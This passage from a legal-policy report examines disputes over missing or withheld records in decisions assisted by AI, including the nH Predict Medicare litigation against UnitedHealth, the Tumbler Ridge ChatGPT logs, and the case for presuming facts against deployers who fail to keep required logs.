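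Both sides agree that a program called nH Predict was involved. It compares a new patient with a database of earlier ones, about six million by Potter's account. *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), by UnitedHealth's lawyers, says the program estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home.

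UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists. They use the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help set the date when they will check whether she still qualifies for cover. On that date a coordinator can approve more days but can't refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. UnitedHealth says the directors decide each case individually and without relying on nH Predict.

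The plaintiffs say that the program in effect replaced the physicians. Potter cites internal documents showing that in 2023 naviHealth wanted stays to come within 1 per cent of the predicted length (about four hours for a seventeen-day stay), and says that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

He also repeats the complaint's best-known figures, that patients who appealed got about 90 per cent of refusals overturned, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The 90 per cent covers only refusals that patients appealed, though people often call it the overall error rate. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, and 180 would succeed. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if even one in ten was wrong, that would be 9,980 mistakes, about 55 times as many as the appeals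 corrected.

Even by UnitedHealth's own account, the prediction helps determine the day on which someone reviews whether to stop paying. That makes it an input to the decision, as this report uses the term, even if the physician never saw it. Refusals that cluster around the predicted day would prove little, because the reviews cluster there too. A better test would compare patients with similar charts whom physicians reviewed on the same day of their stay. If those who had passed their predicted date lost cover more often, the prediction was probably influencing the physicians. A log of who opened each nH Predict report, and when, would be more direct evidence.

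### What the court ordered, and what it refused

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept two contract claims, which depend on UnitedHealth's promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs then asked for seven groups of documents and answers. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins signed the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which ruled on these requests as follows.

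| Subject | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Documents on nursing facilities since 2017, and all discussion of nH Predict | Two kinds of facility where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the program |
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, what it was for, whether its makers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and who they were | Its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
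| Purchase of naviHealth | Papers on expected savings in this kind of care | The companies' overall value and profits |
| Investigations | Those by government into AI and these claims | Internal ones |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other staff |
| Oversight | Papers and members of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board | |
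| Who ended cover | Names and contact details of the staff involved, for 300 members | The same for every member, which UnitedHealth said would mean thousands of employees |

Under the federal rules, the side that wants a document must show that it is relevant, and the other side must then show why producing it would be too burdensome. UnitedHealth argued that nothing from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict, was relevant. Elkins disagreed because the earlier documents could show what changed. According to a Senate report she cited, UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the program.

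She denied the request for the rules and source code because she wasn't persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims, not because they were trade secrets. This follows from the earlier ruling, because if the only question is whether physicians decided, a court doesn't need to know whether the program's estimate was accurate. The families may learn who made the decision, but without the rules and code, nobody outside the company can rerun the prediction about Gene Lokken or find out whether one wrong entry on a form shortened it.

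The order came nearly 28 months after the complaint. It gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply, and the company then asked for another month, citing the difficulty of collecting records going back almost nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court later granted a further short extension. UnitedHealth had already produced nearly 55,000 pages by February. The delay matters because the requests concern old people. *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that Carol Clemens died on 3 January and William Hull on 13 February, two days after the hearing on the documents. Both had brought their claims while they could still have testified. In July the court let their relatives take over the claims.

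In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs want back part of their premiums because, they argue, cover with nH Predict was worth less than the cover they had paid for. UnitedHealth asked in August to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs accuse the company of refusing to release its Medicare pricing documents unless they consented to this defence. UnitedHealth said it hadn't understood their theory of damages until the spring. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

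Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking to proceed as a class action and 6 December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. These dates may have changed, because Georgetown Law's docket lists another scheduling order issued on 18 September. A jury is unlikely to hear how the insurer decided about Lokken until more than five years after his fall.

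If UnitedHealth disobeyed an order to produce a record, the court would have a stronger remedy than if the record had been lost. Rule 37(b) lets a judge treat the disputed facts as established without finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of evidence. That is reasonable, because a party that still has the record can avoid the penalty by handing it over.

### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

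In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Victims, families and the province are suing OpenAI, which wanted to keep her ChatGPT logs from the public and cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for the passages on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

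The case only partly fits this report's subject. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and didn't alert the police, so people there made a decision about an identified person who can no longer testify. If an automated system had flagged her, that decision was AI-assisted. But OpenAI had made no decision about most of those who died. The chats can't show how staff weighed the ban against a call to the police. That would be in the company's internal records. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting.

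### When only one side knows the facts

Courts can also shift the burden of proof without relying on the record. In April 1992 police in Adana, Turkey, arrested a taxi driver, Agit Salman, who died about a day later. The government blamed a heart attack, but he had a broken breastbone and bruises. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000) the European Court of Human Rights held that when events lie wholly or largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, as with a death in custody, the authorities must provide a satisfactory and convincing explanation. Turkey couldn't provide one, so the Court held it responsible for the death.

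Unlike an adverse inference, this did not require anyone to show that a document had existed or that someone had meant to destroy it. The state bore the burden because it controlled both the man and the information. In *Akkum v. Turkey* (2005), the Court extended the reasoning to people whom relatives had found dead in an area under the army's control.

This rule doesn't easily extend to the ventilated patient. She was unconscious in a building that other people ran, but she wasn't a prisoner, and in medical cases the Court mostly asks whether the state has an effective way to investigate deaths. Al-Rawi's family can't use the rule because the United States isn't a party to the European Convention. Even against a European state, they would have to show that he was within its jurisdiction when the missile hit, and for a long time the Court treated bombing abroad as mostly outside its reach.

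The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts part of the burden onto companies. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If claimants present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must then presume that the product was defective if

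- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because the system is complex. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Unlike the AI Act's right to an explanation, the directive expressly allows claims by people who have succeeded to the injured person's rights, including heirs.

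Its preamble even gives missing logs as an example. A product that lacks the means to log its operation, where the law requires them, counts as breaking a safety rule. For most AI systems this will mean nothing until the AI Act's logging duties begin. It also concerns what the manufacturer built. If the tool can keep logs and the hospital switches them off or deletes them, the manufacturer has complied, and the directive doesn't normally make the hospital liable. (A hospital that develops a tool for its own use may count as the manufacturer.)

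A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of this gap. It would have let courts order users of high-risk systems, as well as providers, to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so deployers remain subject to national law.

### The case for a presumption

Legislators who wanted to cover deployers could reason like this:

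1. A rule required the deployer to keep a log, and the deployer knew this before the decision.
2. The deployer could have kept the log cheaply, and the family could not have kept it at all.
3. The subject can't say what happened, and no other evidence fills the gap.
4. If the family still has to prove what the log would have shown, the deployer can gain by not keeping one.
5. So the court should presume against the deployer on the point the log would have settled, unless the deployer proves otherwise.

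At present, hospitals usually have no duty to keep these records. The EU's duties haven't started, and the United States has no general rule. Without a duty, the presumption would penalise hospitals for failing to guess what a court might later want, so the duty has to come first. Where a duty exists, courts already have a precedent for records that nobody made. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a claim about a ferry worker's hearing, the employer had never taken the noise measurements that the law required. The English Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose own breach makes a claim hard to prove runs the risk that the court will find the facts against it.

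The second premise holds for a tool with twelve codes. It is less secure if the provider holds the log, because a small clinic may have no power to demand a copy. But the clinic chose the provider and can try to recover its losses from it if the provider lost the data, whereas the family has no contract with the provider.

The third premise often fails because the provider's server may still have the output or a nurse may remember it. The court should look for such evidence first, as Rule 37(e) requires. The unsupported word of the people who made the decision shouldn't count as a replacement, because the log was meant to check it. Excluding it will sometimes be hard on an honest doctor, as the dead man's statutes were on honest survivors, which is a reason to keep the presumption small.

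The fourth premise is about incentives. Suppose a hospital faces ten lawsuits over such deaths, each worth $1 million, and would lose four with complete logs but only one without them. Keeping no logs saves it $3 million. Most hospitals don't think this way, and many want logs for their own safety reviews. But a few will, and so may an insurer whose lawyers advise on what its software should store. A fine could also remove the advantage, and there is no reason not to have both. A regulator can adjust a fine to the fault, but it leaves the family with no evidence, and someone has to discover the missing log first.

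Even if all four premises hold, they support only a narrow presumption. The arithmetic about lost logs still applies, and a log lost by accident was probably harmless. The argument is that someone must bear the doubt and that it should be whoever could have prevented it, which doesn't justify treating the hospital as if it had killed the patient.

German law has had a presumption of about the right strength since 2013. If a doctor fails to record an important measure that the patient needed, or doesn't keep the file for the required time, the court presumes that the doctor didn't take that measure. It does not presume that the omission caused the harm. Likewise, if the log was missing and the daughter had some evidence that the hospital was using the scoring tool, a court could presume that Dr A saw a result favouring withdrawal before she met the family. The daughter would still have to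 prove that relying on the result was negligent and that it made a difference, and she might well fail on the second point. If the hospital destroyed the log on purpose, a court should be able to go further.

### The two cases under this rule

The presumption would do nothing for al-Rawi's family in an American court, because US law bars almost all claims over combat abroad. But the military could apply the same rule in its own reviews, treating a strike as AI-assisted until its records show otherwise. Moore's statement about that night is ample reason to start with al-Rawi's case. Investigators would then have to retrieve whatever Maven had detected in al-Qaim, the Pentagon would count al-Rawi among the known deaths from AI-assisted strikes, and his family would get a partial answer.

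No published rule seems to have required the missing entry, so the first premise fails. That matters less here than in a lawsuit, because counting a death carries no penalty. Counting it also would not be a finding that Maven had made a mistake.

In the Lokken case, the presumption would matter only if the disclosed documents left a gap. If they didn't show whether the medical director opened the nH Predict report before ending Lokken's cover, a court applying the presumption would assume that the director had seen it. UnitedHealth could rebut this with records showing that directors had no access to the reports, or with notes on Lokken's case that gave other reasons for the decision. The estate would still have to prove that the prediction, rather than the physician's judgment, had in effect determined the outcome.

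As the law stands, a judge probably couldn't go that far. The ten-year rule for private Medicare plans doesn't clearly cover predictions. UnitedHealth's duty to preserve evidence for this lawsuit began no later than November 2023, when the estates sued. If the company had kept its logs of who opened what for only six months, the entry about Lokken would have been gone for most of that year by then. Deleting it would not have broken any duty under Rule 37(e) unless the company had expected a lawsuit at the time.

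### Accidents, military secrets and trade secrets

Keeping a second copy makes it very unlikely that a hospital which did its best will lose a point in court because a server failed. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, and the two are in different places under different management, both will be lost about once in 10,000 cases. The hospital could also rebut the presumption with the provider's records or by rerunning the tool on the facts in the chart. In the few remaining cases, either an innocent hospital or an innocent family has to bear the loss, and the hospital can insure against it.

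Armies have a better objection, since a strike file can reveal what their sensors can see. But whether AI helped choose a target is seldom that kind of secret, and a US official had already disclosed it to the press for the night of al-Qaim. For the rest of the file, the history of American secrecy law is a warning against taking the objection on trust. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia and killed nine men, including three civilians whose widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, citing secret equipment on board, and wouldn't let even the trial judge read it, so he treated the government's negligence as established. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court overturned his decision, also without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified it in the 1990s, a daughter of one of the dead men found that it described poor maintenance and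 said little about the equipment. The families tried to reopen the case and failed.

A judge who had read the report in private could have protected any real secret and still let the widows learn about the maintenance. So an army should be able to avoid the presumption by showing the file to a judge or inspector with clearance, and the presumption should apply if the army refuses. Some governments would accept the presumption to protect a source, and they should be free to do so if they compensate the family.

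Companies that plead trade secrets have less to protect than they suggest. Telling Beth's son that the program predicted seventeen days reveals almost nothing about how it works. The rules behind the prediction are more valuable, but courts routinely let only the other side's lawyers and experts see such material, and the EU directive provides for similar limits. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, saying it was a trade secret. After the state had to disclose it, experts found serious errors in the data behind it, and in 2016 a federal court held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Many of the people whose budgets it had cut would have struggled to explain its flaws to a court.
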